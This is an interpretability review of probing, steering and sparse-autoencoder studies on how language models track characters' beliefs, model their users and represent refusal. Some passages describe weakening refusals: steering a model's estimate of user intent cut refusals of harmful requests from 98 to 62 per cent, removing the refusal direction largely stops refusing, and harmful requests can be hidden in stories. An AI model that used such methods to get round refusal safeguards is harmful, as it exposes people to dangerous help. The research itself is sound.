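Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) probed two small chatbot models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat, using the BigToM stories. After each story they added a line headed "Belief" with a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk". They recorded the activations of each attention head (one of many small units that compute attention in parallel) at the statement's last token. For each head they trained one probe to predict whether the statement was true from the point of view of a character such as Noor, and another to predict whether it was true for an all-knowing reader (the "oracle").

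| Does Noor see the swap? | Statement | True for the oracle | True for Noor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Almond milk | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | Oat milk | No | No |
| No | Almond milk | Yes | No |
| No | Oat milk | No | Yes |

In Mistral, many heads accurately predicted the oracle's view. Most predicted Noor's view no better than chance, but a group in the middle layers exceeded 80 per cent accuracy.

The probed text gave Noor's first action, the swap, and whether she saw it, and the added line then proposed a specific belief. The model only had to check whether Noor held that belief, not produce the belief itself. The added line therefore worked much like a question, so the experiment shows what the model computes after a question-like prompt.

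The labels do make this check a real inference. Let *o* be +1 if the statement is true for the oracle and −1 if it is false, and let *s* be +1 if Noor saw the swap and −1 if she did not. The label for Noor's view is then the product

*n = s·o*

When the four rows of the table are equally common, neither *s* nor *o* alone predicts *n* better than chance. A linear probe that could read both only as separate signals would classify at most three of the four rows correctly, or 75 per cent. The heads that scored above 80 per cent therefore probably carry some combination of the two. But the margin is small, and selecting the best of about a thousand heads somewhat inflates its score.

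To test whether Mistral uses this information, Zhu and colleagues asked it what Noor believed and gave it two possible answers. Without steering, it was right in 95 per cent of the stories where the character saw the change but only 33 per cent of those where the character missed it, so it mostly answered with what was true rather than what the character believed. The researchers then steered the most informative heads towards "true for the character, false for the oracle". Accuracy rose to 66 per cent on the false beliefs and fell to 85 per cent on the true ones. Mistral got both versions right in 58 per cent of stories, up from 31 per cent without steering. Steering in random directions gave 32 per cent.

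The DeepSeek result is less convincing. Accuracy on false beliefs rose from 47 to 74 per cent, but accuracy on true beliefs fell from 73 to 63 per cent, and the share of cases with both right barely changed, from 37 to 38 per cent. Steering may have made DeepSeek give the outdated answer more often, whatever the character had seen.

### How a model looks back

*Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces how a model answers questions about what the characters in a short story believe. The experiments mainly used Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers, and stories with two characters. In a typical story, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model has to say what one of them believes a container holds, or "unknown" if the character cannot know.

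The researchers call the mechanism a lookback. The model copies one piece of reference information to two places. One copy, the address, sits at an earlier token next to some useful content, the payload. The other copy, the pointer, goes to a later token. Attention matches the pointer with the address and brings the payload forward. (The pointer forms the query and the address forms the key.)

When neither character sees what the other does, answering a question about Carla and the cup takes four steps:

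1. The model gives each character, container and drink an ordering ID, which marks it as the first or second of its kind. Bob, the bottle and beer are first, while Carla, the cup and coffee are second.
2. At the token "coffee", it stores the IDs of Carla and the cup together with the ID of the drink. This binds the three.
3. After the question, it copies the IDs of Carla and the cup to the last token of the prompt. They match the pair stored at "coffee", and attention retrieves the drink's ID, "second".
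4. It uses "second" as a new pointer, finds the drink with that ID, and retrieves the word "coffee".

One experiment separates the last two steps. The answer to the original prompt was coffee, the second drink. The researchers wrote another prompt with the characters and containers in reverse order and with new drinks, to which the answer was tea, the first drink. They copied the activations at the last token of this prompt into the same position in the original. If those activations contained the word "tea", the model should answer tea. If they contained only the ID "first", it should answer beer, which was the first drink in the original story but not the right answer to either prompt. The model answered beer when the researchers copied activations from layers 34 to 52, and tea when they copied them from beyond layer 56. So the last token holds a pointer to the drink in the earlier layers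 and the word itself in the later ones. A similar experiment at the drink tokens located the stored IDs in layers 33 to 38.

Other stories state who can watch whom, for example that Bob can observe Carla's actions but she cannot observe his. The model turns this into a visibility ID, which encodes the relation between the observer and the person observed. It uses that ID in a further lookback to retrieve information about Carla and add it to what Bob knows. When the model is asked what Bob believes is in the cup, it can then answer "coffee" instead of "unknown".

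Prakash and colleagues found evidence for the same mechanism in BigToM stories and in two other models. They ran each experiment on 80 samples that the model answered correctly, so the results provide little information about what happens when it answers incorrectly.

### What a probe could find before the question

A model reads about Bob and Carla before it receives the question. With *n* characters and *m* containers, there are *nm* possible questions about what a character thinks a container holds, and *n(n − 1)m* about what one character thinks another believes. For five characters and five containers, that makes 25 questions of the first kind and 100 of the second. Storing one set of IDs per event takes much less work than preparing every answer in advance, and the same IDs can serve any of these questions. Prakash and colleagues offer a similar explanation of why training would produce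 lookbacks.

The mechanism leads to specific predictions about Bob, who watches Carla pour the coffee:

| Where the probe reads | What it should find | What it should miss |
|---|---|---|
| "Coffee" in the story | The order of the character and container bound to the drink | Whether Bob knows about the coffee |
| The sentence about who can watch whom | That Bob can observe Carla | Bob's belief about the cup |
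| Last token after the question, layers 34 to 52 | Whether the answer is the first or second drink | The word "coffee" |
| Last token after the question, beyond layer 56 | The word "coffee" | |

If the sentence about visibility follows the actions, the first row holds because the activations at "coffee" cannot depend on later text. A probe for Carla's own belief would probably succeed at that token, but only because she poured the coffee herself, so her belief matches what happened. The beliefs of observers, such as Bob, are a better test.

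At the end of the story, before any question, a linear probe for Bob's belief should therefore detect little, even though the model would answer a question about it correctly a few tokens later. That null result would be a false negative, and the belief would be context-gated. The information needed to derive it would already be in the activations, spread over several positions. A powerful nonlinear probe with access to all those positions could derive Bob's belief, but the probe would then be making the inference itself.

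These are predictions. A lookback explains how the model can produce its answer after the question, but it does not rule out additional calculation during the story. Instructions that ask for characters' beliefs before the story begins may also lead the model to work out those beliefs before the question, and a truly neutral story might evoke less.

The probes of Zhu and colleagues cannot settle this, because their labels depend on the added statement and are undefined before it appears. Of the two factors in *n = s·o*, only *s* exists at the end of the story, and the text states it outright, which leaves no headroom. A better test would use equal numbers of two kinds of story, one where the coworker replaces oat milk with almond and one where the coworker replaces almond milk with oat. The probe would read the last token of the story and predict whether Noor believes the pitcher contains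 oat milk. This label also depends on the product of two factors, the original milk and whether Noor saw the swap. A score well above 75 per cent would show that the model combines them without being asked a question.

### Stated and inferred beliefs

Tracking a belief that a text states is a different task for a model from inferring one. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, compared the two in models from the Qwen, Mistral and OLMo families. A stated belief reads "Anna believes the cup is blue". For an inferred one, Anna paints the cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only Anna. Changing which painter Carol saw switched the answer about her belief in 99 per cent of cases in Qwen2.5-7B. Adding a clause about visibility after a stated belief left the answer unchanged in every case in Qwen and in 95 per cent in Mistral.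 A probing dataset full of sentences like "Anna believes the cup is blue" therefore tests whether the model keeps track of what it has read, not whether it can infer a belief from what someone saw.

The two kinds of belief do share a later stage of processing. Steele and colleagues found a small part of the activations, which they call the value slot, that controls the colour in the answer. A slot identified from one kind of belief also controlled answers about the other. But the slot does not determine whether the answer concerns someone's belief or reality. A slot identified from questions about beliefs changed answers about reality 89 to 95 per cent as strongly as answers about beliefs, depending on the model.

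That selection happens at the last token of the question, in a separate part of the activations that the researchers call a router. When they copied in router activations from a prompt about another object with another colour, the answer always switched from the true colour to the believed one, not to the colour in the other prompt. Removing the router from OLMo-2-7B reduced its accuracy on questions about beliefs from 96 per cent to zero.

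When given only "The cup is", with no question about anyone's belief, the models completed the sentence with the true colour in 75 to 100 per cent of cases. A neutral continuation would therefore rarely require Anna's view.

A probe can nevertheless appear to find the difference between belief and reality earlier in the text. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a linear probe at the colour word distinguished the clause about Anna's belief from the one about reality with perfect accuracy in every layer from 1 to 28. The preceding words "believes" and "in reality" identify the clause, so a text-only classifier would presumably do as well. Although the probe can read this information at the colour word, the value slot there does not select whose view the answer reports. These experiments all use short, uniform sentences, so the results may not hold for longer stories in which beliefs change several times.

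### Different wordings of the same story

The question or statement prompts the inference, so its wording could affect what a probe finds. Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* on 12 Llama-2 and Pythia models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They used the BigToM stories and again read the activations at the end of an added belief statement, but from whole layers rather than single heads.

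With the original wording, accuracy for the oracle's view was close to 100 per cent in most models and 95 per cent in the smallest. Accuracy for the character's view was about 80 per cent in Llama-2-13B and 60 per cent in Pythia-12B. Chatbot training raised the best accuracy by 20 points in the 7-billion-parameter Llama, by 11 in the 13-billion version and by 5 in the largest.

The researchers then changed the prompts in four ways:

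- They put ten random tokens before the belief statement.
- They added a second belief statement, taken from another story.
- They specified that the statement referred to the end of the story.
- They stated the character's initial belief, for example that Noor believes the pitcher contains oat milk.

Accuracy for the character's view generally fell with the first three changes. The misleading second statement lowered every model's accuracy, and specifying the time did not help, though the researchers had expected it to. Accuracy for the oracle's view stayed high, at around 95 per cent even with the misleading statement. Stating the initial belief raised accuracy for the character's view, but it also supplies part of the answer, because in every story where Noor misses the swap, her initial belief is still her belief at the end.

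Bortoletto and colleagues conclude that models represent the all-knowing view robustly and other people's beliefs in a way that is brittle. That describes the scores well, but the difference need not come from anything peculiar to other minds. The character's label depends on two facts and the oracle's on only one of them. Suppose that a model determines *o* correctly with probability *A* and *s* with probability *B*, with independent errors. Their product is then correct with probability

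*AB + (1 − A)(1 − B)*

If *A* is 0.95 and *B* is 0.90, this comes to 0.86. If a change of wording lowers *B* to 0.80, the result drops to 0.77, while accuracy for the oracle's view stays at 0.95. A task about photographs or maps with an extra fact of this kind might be just as brittle. The models' tendency to default to reality could also contribute, since they would then give the oracle's view without having to select it.

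In this study's controls, probes trained on randomly shuffled labels stayed at chance, which shows that they could not memorise arbitrary answers. The controls do not rule out helpful cues in the wording, because shuffling also breaks the link between those cues and the labels.

In early layers, some probes scored well below chance. In the 2025 version of the paper, Bortoletto and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, because probes on Llama-2-7B-chat returned to chance when training stopped after fewer than ten steps. They also report that Zhu and colleagues' code raised all scores below 50 per cent to exactly 50. Some heads that appeared to be at chance for Noor's view may therefore have scored below chance.

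Testing one wording is not enough to interpret a null result. Adding ten meaningless tokens before the statement changes the score for Noor's belief, even though the facts of her story and the model's weights stay the same. A low score on a single prompt may therefore reflect the prompt as much as the model.

### Photographs and program variables

Even when a prompt evokes a signal, the signal may have little to do with people. As described earlier, Sahin and colleagues found that components which respond to Alice's mistaken belief also respond to an outdated photograph and to a copied variable in Python. The false-photograph task comes from developmental psychology, where it is a control for false-belief tasks. In humans, one brain region involved in thinking about other minds responds more to false beliefs than to false photographs.

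Sahin and colleagues measured the overlap in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct by replacing the output of each of its 1,920 attention heads in turn and recording how much the answer changed. The pattern of effects for a mismatch between belief and reality correlated at 0.87 with the pattern for Python variables and at 0.76 with the pattern for photographs. Such a close match with code would be surprising if the mechanism were mainly about minds, or even about stories.

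The overlap was less complete when the researchers steered the model. A direction computed from Python programs had 75 per cent as much effect on belief answers as one computed from belief stories. The belief-story direction had 68 per cent of the full effect on photograph questions and only 36 per cent on code. The model may therefore also use something specific to each task, although differences in wording could produce the same result.

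The signal seems to influence which location the model attends to when retrieving the answer. Sahin and colleagues computed the average difference in activations between false-belief and true-belief stories, and subtracted it from the activations for false-belief stories just before the heads that retrieve the answer. Those heads then attended more to the truck's current location than to its old one. Adding the difference to true-belief stories had the opposite effect. They suggest that the signal selects either the stored or the current value, and that a lookback then retrieves the selected value. Because their stories contain only two locations, they could not rule out a simpler bias towards one of them.

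They took all these measurements at the last token, after the question, so the experiment does not show whether the model registers the mismatch while reading. It also covers only simple tasks in which one record goes out of date once.

A general mechanism would also explain part of a steering result from Bortoletto and colleagues, who computed a vector from the difference between activations on correct and incorrect answers about beliefs. In the hardest BigToM task, which requires inferring a character's belief from their actions, adding this vector raised the share of stories that Llama-2-13B-chat answered correctly in both versions from 31 to 87 per cent. They interpret the vector as a direction for taking someone else's perspective. But it also improved answers to control stories in which an irrelevant event, such as a musician starting to play, replaced the swap. This suggests that the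 vector partly encodes a preference for correct answers.

To show that a probe detects beliefs, a researcher should also test it on photographs and program variables. If it works equally well on those, "outdated record" is a better description of what it detects than "false belief". Stories in which two people hold different beliefs about the same object would be a stricter test, since a general mismatch signal wouldn't show whose belief is out of date. The ordering IDs in a lookback could show this, but they aren't specifically social either, since the same kind of label could distinguish two boxes.

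The remaining specifically social element in these stories is the rule that people usually don't know about events they have neither witnessed nor heard about. A model trained only on code has to track when a copied variable keeps its old value, but it doesn't need that rule. A mismatch signal in such a model would not be evidence that it holds information about people.

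## What a chatbot represents about its user

When someone asks a chatbot, "How should I style my hair for a formal event?", a suitable reply depends on facts that the message leaves out, such as the person's gender and age. Training favours replies that suit the person asking, so a model that estimates those facts from earlier clues should do better. Researchers call such an estimate a user model. By contrast, a language model has little reason to estimate who wrote an encyclopedia article on hairstyles, because the conventions of the genre make the next sentence much the same whoever is writing.

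This argument gives a reason to expect user models, but it doesn't show that they exist. It also leaves open whether a chatbot forms its estimate of the user while reading every message or only when the reply depends on it, as seems to happen with characters' emotions.

### Probes with and without an added question

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, looked for an internal model of the user in Llama-2-Chat-13B, now an old chatbot. They found no suitable collection of real conversations labelled with facts about the user, so they had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat write 13,900 conversations with invented users, varying age (four groups), gender (two), education (three) and socioeconomic status (three). They told both models to make sure that each conversation reflected the attribute.

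Chen and colleagues trained two kinds of linear probe on these conversations. For the reading probes, they added the start of a chatbot reply, "I think the [attribute] of this user is", and recorded the activations at its last token. For the control probes, they recorded the activations at the end of the user's last message, with nothing added. They then used each probe's direction to steer the model while it answered 30 questions per attribute. The model answered each question twice, steered once towards each of two contrasting groups, such as adolescents and older adults. GPT-4 had to match the two answers to the two groups, so guessing would succeed half the time.

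| Attribute | Reading probe accuracy | Control probe accuracy | Steering success, reading | Steering success, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Gender | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Education | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.97 |

The added words work like a question about the user, but they raised accuracy by only 0.02 or 0.03, so in these conversations the attribute was almost as readable before the question as after it. But every accuracy was above 0.9, which left little room for a larger difference.

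Chen and colleagues also tested the gender probes on real text, without retraining them. They took five comments from each of 3,044 Reddit users whose gender was known and placed them in a user message. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for men and for women, was 0.85 for the reading probe and 0.70 for the control probe. Chance is 0.5, so the question nearly doubled the margin above chance.

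The question may have led the model to compute the writer's gender, in which case this knowledge is partly context-gated. It may instead have made the gender easier for the probe to detect. Every input to the reading probe ends with the same words, so the activations there may differ less between invented chats and Reddit comments than they do at the end of a user's message. Chen and colleagues favour an explanation of this second kind, in which the reading probe's task stayed the same while the control probe had not been trained on any request like a pile of Reddit comments. Training both probes from scratch on the Reddit data would help distinguish the two explanations, because a remaining gap would suggest that the difference lies in the model.

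The ranking reversed for steering, where the control probes succeeded on 117 of the 120 questions and the reading probes on 105. Chen and colleagues suggest that the control probes did better because they learned from activations for many kinds of request, rather than only for the task of describing the user. An added question may therefore evoke, among other things, preparation for naming the attribute, which differs somewhat from the information that shapes an ordinary reply. Adding the question is a good way to test whether a model can estimate something about its user, but probing at the end of the user's message is better for finding out what influences the reply.

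Asking a chatbot about its user is a much less sensitive test than probing, because a trained reluctance to guess can look like a lack of knowledge. When asked in a user message for the user's gender, Llama-2-Chat declined to guess in 88 per cent of conversations and was right in only 10 per cent. When the researchers instead began its reply with "I think the gender of this user is" and let it finish the sentence, it was right in 86 per cent. In one example, the middle layers already favoured the correct gender, but the last two layers overrode it.

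### What the wording gives away

The instructions asked for conversations that reflected the attribute, so the words alone may reveal it. Garg trained baseline classifiers on short sequences of words and characters from the same conversations, without a language model. They scored 0.98 for age, 0.92 for gender, 0.97 for education and 0.96 for socioeconomic status. Every reading probe scores within the 95 per cent interval around the corresponding baseline, and every control probe scores slightly below the baseline. Classifiers given only the user's messages still scored between 0.91 and 0.98.

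That leaves headroom of only 0.02 to 0.08, which is too little for the probes' accuracies to show whether Llama-2-Chat has a user model. Probes could reach about 0.95 accuracy on a model with a detailed estimate of its user or on one that merely carried forward the user's vocabulary.

The classifiers relied partly on the style of whichever model wrote the conversation. When Garg trained them on conversations by GPT-3.5 and tested them on conversations by Llama-2-Chat, their scores fell to 0.88 for age, 0.76 for gender and 0.90 for socioeconomic status. A probe would have more room to outperform the classifiers on that split, but Chen and colleagues trained and tested their probes on both sources together, so there is no published probe score to compare.

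Chen and colleagues cited the general rise in accuracy from layer to layer as evidence that their probes detected more than the raw text. But copied vocabulary could produce the same rise, because the activations at the word "is" represent only that word before the first layer, and anything about the conversation has to reach those activations through attention.

In a colloquium talk, Viegas (2024), a co-author of the dashboard study, described the problem as a choice between "a world model or a word model". When a user writes, "I own a Rolls-Royce car!", the socioeconomic probe predicts that the user is wealthy. The probe may be detecting the chatbot's estimate of the user's wealth or just the name of an expensive car. Testing it on "I wash my employer's Rolls-Royce" would help distinguish the two, since a probe that had learned only the car's name would label both users wealthy.

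*Artificial Impressions* (2025) reports that probes for a model's impressions of warmth and competence beat a text-only baseline, a bag-of-words classifier. This baseline counts words but ignores their order, so the classifiers Garg used would be a harder test.

### What steering adds

Steering avoids the problem of narrow headroom because it tests whether a direction affects replies. When Chen and colleagues steered the model towards low socioeconomic status, it stopped offering direct flights to Hawaii and replied that there were none. In a separate test, 19 participants could see and change the probes' predictions on a dashboard. One man asked for a ten-day itinerary for the Maldives, and after he set his status to low, the model planned eight days. Llama-2-Chat therefore has directions that change its replies to suit different kinds of people, which is better evidence for a user model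 than the probe accuracies are.

The steering experiment doesn't show that an ordinary user's messages shift the model's activations along the directions it used. The researchers added the direction at ten layers for every token of the reply, which may produce activations that no conversation would. A direction learned from older users who talk about retirement might also only push the reply towards retirement, and GPT-4 would still match that reply to the older user.

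One observation from the participants did not depend on steering. The man who asked about the Maldives kept getting suggestions for dresses when he asked what to wear. He had given no explicit information about his gender, and the dashboard showed the model was treating him as female. Chen and colleagues saw several cases like this, in which the probe was wrong about the person but matched the model's behaviour. A user model would produce this pattern, though these are anecdotes from a small study.

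The study's accuracy figure is weaker evidence. After six turns, the dashboard was right about age, gender and education 78 per cent of the time on average. But all 19 participants had a university degree, at least 17 were between 18 and 34, and 11 were women. A dashboard that always displayed "adult, college-educated, female" would have been right at least 82 per cent of the time.

Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, ran steering experiments with better controls on three newer models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. After each of about 58,000 conversations, they asked the model multiple-choice questions about 13 attributes of the user, from gender to intent. They then trained a linear map that compresses the activations at the conversation's last token into 128 numbers, and another that writes those numbers into a copy of the model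 that has not seen the conversation. They adjusted both maps until the copy gave answers similar to the original model's.

In Llama 3.1 8B, steering through these maps changed the answer about the chosen attribute in 78 per cent of cases, compared with 21 per cent for a direction computed from the ordinary activations and 13 per cent for a random direction. A weak steering effect may therefore mean only that the researcher found a poor direction. However, steering through the maps was not very selective, as it also changed answers about the other 12 attributes in 37 per cent of cases.

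Holmov and colleagues also shifted Llama's estimate of the user's intent from adversarial to benign while it answered a fixed set of harmful requests. Refusals fell from 98 to 62 per cent. Shifting its estimate of the user's gender had about the same effect as shifting a random direction. They conclude that refusal depends partly on the model's estimate of who it is talking to. However, the intent direction may partly encode how harmful the request looks, which could also explain the drop. More than half of their conversations were adversarial prompts from a safety dataset, in which hostile users and harmful-looking requests tend to occur together.

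### Stereotyped topics and the answers they change

Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, object that the invented users in the dashboard study reveal their attributes mostly through stereotypes introduced by the model that wrote the conversations. Their own conversations follow templates in which the user may state a demographic group in the introduction, then asks for advice in six rounds about food, drinks, hobbies or character traits. The items are either neutral, such as bread, or associated with a group, such as miso soup for Asian users.

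Neplenbroek and her co-authors trained probes only on the introductions, with an extra class for "no information", and applied them later in the conversation. These probes used the same added words as the reading probes. In Gemma 2 9B, the probe predicted "Asian" in 7.4 per cent of neutral conversations and 98.8 per cent of conversations with stereotypically Asian items. In Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were zero and 24.6 per cent.

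Direct questions revealed almost none of this. When the user asked "What is my race?" or a similar question, no model named the stereotyped group in more than 2 per cent of answers. Indirect requests sometimes revealed it. After a conversation with stereotypically Asian content, the user asked Llama for a story about a festival "from my culture", and Llama included Korean street food and K-pop. A tester who relied on direct questions would have missed this influence on the replies.

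A model can write the story without estimating who the user is, since talk of Asian food makes more Asian food likely in any story. In a stricter condition, users stated their gender and then discussed items associated with another gender. For every pair of genders, Gemma's answers to indirect requests mentioned the stereotyped gender more often, by 7.8 to 26.3 percentage points. The stereotypes therefore had an effect despite the users' plain statements, although association with the topic could still explain part of the increase.

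The same experiments show that a probe can miss information in a conversation or indicate information that isn't there. When an introduction stated the user's age and six neutral rounds followed, OLMo's probe was right only 67 per cent of the time. The statement was still in the conversation, so missing clues cannot explain the errors. In neutral conversations that gave no hint of age, the probes for Llama and Gemma drifted towards "child". This second kind of error can occur when a probe is applied to text unlike its training data.

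### Low scores in natural conversations

Real users rarely state their age or describe their favourite food to hint at who they are. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) used 8,011 conversations by 1,500 people from 75 countries and 26,521 by 1,220 people in India and the United States. The participants had reported their own demographics. The researchers trained linear probes in Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B at the last token of each conversation, without adding a question.

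The probes were scored by macro F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms for each group and weights all groups equally. The best scores were around 0.4 with all groups included. With two equally common groups, such as users aged 18 to 24 and those over 55, the best scores were around 0.7, compared with about 0.5 for guessing. Most probes beat guessing in some of the later layers, but none came near the scores on invented users.

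One possible reason is that the texts contain few clues. In 19,981 of the conversations from India and the United States, participants opened with a message written by the dataset's makers. Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues also asked a much larger model, Kimi K2.6, to infer demographics from the other dataset. It did better than always choosing the largest group for only two attributes, gender (58.6 against 49.8 per cent) and English proficiency (70.4 against 58.9). For education it scored 33.0 against 59.7, and it never guessed that anyone was 55 or older.

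Kimi's failures suggest that the texts allow only low accuracy, but they don't measure the limit, because Kimi answered without written reasoning and a model's stated guess can understate what it has computed. The texts do contain some clues, since younger users talked more about job searches and older ones more about elections. A classifier given only the topic might match the probes, but the study compared the probes only with random guessing and with always guessing the largest group.

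The models might also have been able to estimate the user's demographics but not have done so by the last token, because nothing in the prompt required it. Holmov and colleagues' labels help test this because each one is the model's own answer when asked about the user. The conversation and the weights fully determine that answer, so a perfect probe would score 1 even if the conversation held few clues about the user. Linear probes on the last token, before any question, predicted these answers with a macro F1 of 0.70 to 0.72. Much of what the models would answer about their users was therefore already readable. They may compute the rest only after the question, or encode it in a way that a linear probe misses.

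This result is limited because the adversarial prompts probably made attributes such as intent easy to predict. The only lower baseline used random vectors, so we don't know how well the text alone would predict these attributes. The labels also record the model's estimates of the user, which may be wrong. When Holmov and colleagues decoded the average of all their user vectors, they got a male, European, middle-income user, with low confidence in those attributes. If a model's estimates stay close to such a default for most people, they will predict real demographics badly, even if a probe can read them accurately.

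The remaining explanation is that the probe is weak. Holmov and colleagues trained probes on ordinary requests preceded by explicit cues about the user. These probes scored 0.98 or 0.99 on similar text but only 0.39 to 0.43 on the natural and adversarial conversations, where probes trained on such conversations scored 0.70 to 0.72. Some of the drop may have occurred because the labels changed from what a cue stated to what the model would answer. Even so, a researcher with only the cue-trained probes would have greatly underestimated what the activations contain.

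Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues avoided this mistake by training their probes on natural conversations, but they had little data. A probe on Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 weights to fit for each group, and some groups, such as widowed or Muslim users, included few people.

The best-supported explanation for the low demographic scores is that the conversations contained only weak clues to users' demographics, because a result that involves no probe also supports it. When the researchers added questions about what salary to ask for, the average recommendations for the most distinct groups differed by at most $571, while individual conversations led to differences of up to $20,000. Gemma's salary recommendations to two users differed by about $1,680 on average if they had discussed different topics, whether or not they belonged to the same group, and by about $1,500 if they had discussed the same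 topic. The models evidently made little use of demographics in this advice, though they might have inferred them. Repeating the probes after "I think the age of this user is" would test this directly.

### The same request from different users

A better test uses conversations that determine the user's attribute without giving it away through vocabulary, and ends each one with the same request, such as "Can you suggest something to do this weekend?" Suppose the earlier turns mention the user and a neighbour, each of whom is either retired or at school. In one conversation the user has a pension to collect and the neighbour has an exam, and in another they are the other way round. All four combinations are equally common, so knowing the neighbour's age doesn't help predict the user's. Because the final request is always the same, any difference between the activations there must come from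 the earlier turns.

A classifier that counts words can tell how many of the two people are retired, but not which one is the user. It is right when both are the same age and guesses when they differ, so its accuracy is 75 per cent overall and 50 per cent on the mixed conversations. The researcher should score the mixed conversations separately. Testing on new cues, such as a care home and homework, would prevent a classifier from succeeding by memorising phrases, and the report should give the text-only score on the same split. Human readers can confirm that the texts make the user's age clear, which would put the highest achievable accuracy close to 100 per cent.

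The neighbour also provides a comparison for the probe. If the probe can read both people's ages equally well at the final request, the model may only be recording what the text mentioned. If it can read the user's age better, the model distinguishes the person it has to answer from the neighbour.

Half of the conversations should end with a request where the user's age doesn't matter, such as converting 40 miles to kilometres. The researcher would probe the model at the end of the request and again after "I think the age of this user is", and would also have the model complete that sentence and answer the original request. The results would distinguish between the explanations.

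| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Probes stay at the floor and the model cannot tell the user's age | The model cannot make the inference |
| Probes succeed only after the added question | The question evokes the estimate |
| Probes succeed after the weekend request but not the conversion | A request that depends on age evokes the estimate |
| Probes succeed after both requests | The model computes the estimate whether or not it needs it |
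| Probes fail, but the weekend suggestions suit the user's age | The probe is too weak or in the wrong place |

If a probe can read the user's age from the model's activations, the researcher can test whether the model uses that information. Suppose a retired user and a schoolchild each end a conversation by asking for weekend suggestions. The researcher copies the activations at that request from the retired user's conversation into the schoolchild's. The model is using an estimate of the user's age if its suggestions then shift toward those it would give a retired person, but do not change when the copied activations come from a conversation that differs from the schoolchild's only in the age of a neighbour the child mentions.

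## Refusal features found in chat data and missed in web text

A chatbot that refuses harmful requests has to recognise when someone is asking for something harmful, and it can't do this from alarming words alone. A user may paste in bomb-making instructions and ask only how many words they contain, or may hide a dangerous request inside a harmless-looking story. Refusal therefore depends on social knowledge, because the chatbot has to work out what the person wants.

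The probes described so far each look for a property that a researcher chose in advance. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels, and researchers look through the features it finds for anything of interest. A 2024 experiment on a small chatbot showed that, because of the text used to train it, an autoencoder can lack a feature for harmful requests even when the model has that concept.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

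A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild another model's activations from a few components at a time. Let *h* be the activations at one token. The autoencoder turns them into a much longer list of numbers, *f₁* to *f_M*, and sets most of these to zero. It then rebuilds the activations as

*ĥ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_M d_M + c*

The directions *d* and the constant *c* are the same for every token. Training minimises the average of

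*‖h − ĥ‖² + λ·(penalty for active features)*

The first term rewards accurate rebuilding. The second keeps the number of active features low, often at 50 to 100 out of tens of thousands. Because so few can be active, many features respond mainly to something a person can recognise, such as question marks. The full set of features is called a dictionary. To interpret a feature, researchers read the texts on which its *f* is largest.

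### One chat feature against 32 from web text

To test a dictionary, researchers need something to look for that they already know is there. The 2024 experiment used the refusal direction:

*r = (mean of h over harmful requests) − (mean of h over harmless requests)*

Earlier work found that removing this direction from a chatbot's activations largely stops it from refusing. The researchers computed *r* from 64 pairs of requests, using activations from the last token of the prompt in a middle layer of Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, a small model even at the time.

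They trained two autoencoders on that layer, one on web text and the other on people's conversations with various chatbots. Both had 32,768 features, 400 million training tokens and otherwise identical settings.

The two autoencoders were fairly close on the usual measure of quality, the share of variance in the activations that they reproduced. On chats, the chat autoencoder reproduced 81 per cent and the web-text autoencoder 75 per cent. On web text, the chat autoencoder reproduced 74 per cent and the web-text autoencoder 81 per cent.

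They differed much more on the refusal direction. When an autoencoder rebuilds both averages, the constant *c* cancels in the subtraction, leaving a sum over features:

*r̂ = Σ (mean f_j on harmful requests − mean f_j on harmless requests)·d_j*

The researchers took the features with the largest differences, refitted their weights, and measured how much of *r* remained unexplained. It took more than 32 web-text features to explain more of *r* than a single chat feature did. This selection method may not give the best possible set of 32, but the chat dictionary also did better on a simpler measure, since it contained a feature much closer to *r* than any in the web-text dictionary.

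The features also differed in meaning. The two most important chat features were active at the end of harmful requests, just before the reply. One of the two most important web-text features was often active at the end of the chatbot's replies, and the other was active on line breaks, often in text about chemistry. Another web-text feature was active on words such as "bomb" and "terrorists", so it seemed to represent mentions of harm in general.

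To check whether the model used these features, the researchers removed the features' directions from its activations while it responded to 100 harmful requests. Removing the best chat feature suppressed refusals slightly more than removing *r* itself. Removing the best web-text feature had less effect.

The researchers then repeated the training on the base model, the version of Qwen before chat training. A dictionary trained on the base model's activations from chats reconstructed the refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model's activations from web text. The choice of text therefore mattered more than whether the model was chat-trained.

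### Why a rare concept loses its place

A dictionary has a limited number of features, and training favours those that most reduce the average error. If a concept is present on a share *q* of the training tokens, and a feature for it would remove a squared error of *e* each time, the feature reduces the average error by about *q·e*, ignoring the penalty. A rare concept has a small *q*, so training gives features to more common concepts instead, however clearly the model represents the rare one.

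A hypothetical example illustrates how large the effect can be. Suppose a chat dataset and a web dataset each contain a million texts, or 400 million tokens, and a harmful request affects the activations at the five tokens after it. If 5 per cent of chats contain such a request, the concept is present at 250,000 tokens. If one web page in 100,000 contains one, it is present at only 50. A feature for a chemical term that occurs 1,000 times in the web dataset would then remove 20 times as much error in total as a feature for harmful requests, if both remove the same amount each time they occur.

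A general feature for mentions of harm makes a dedicated one even less useful. The general feature is already active on many harmful requests and removes part of the error, which leaves a smaller *e* for the dedicated feature to remove.

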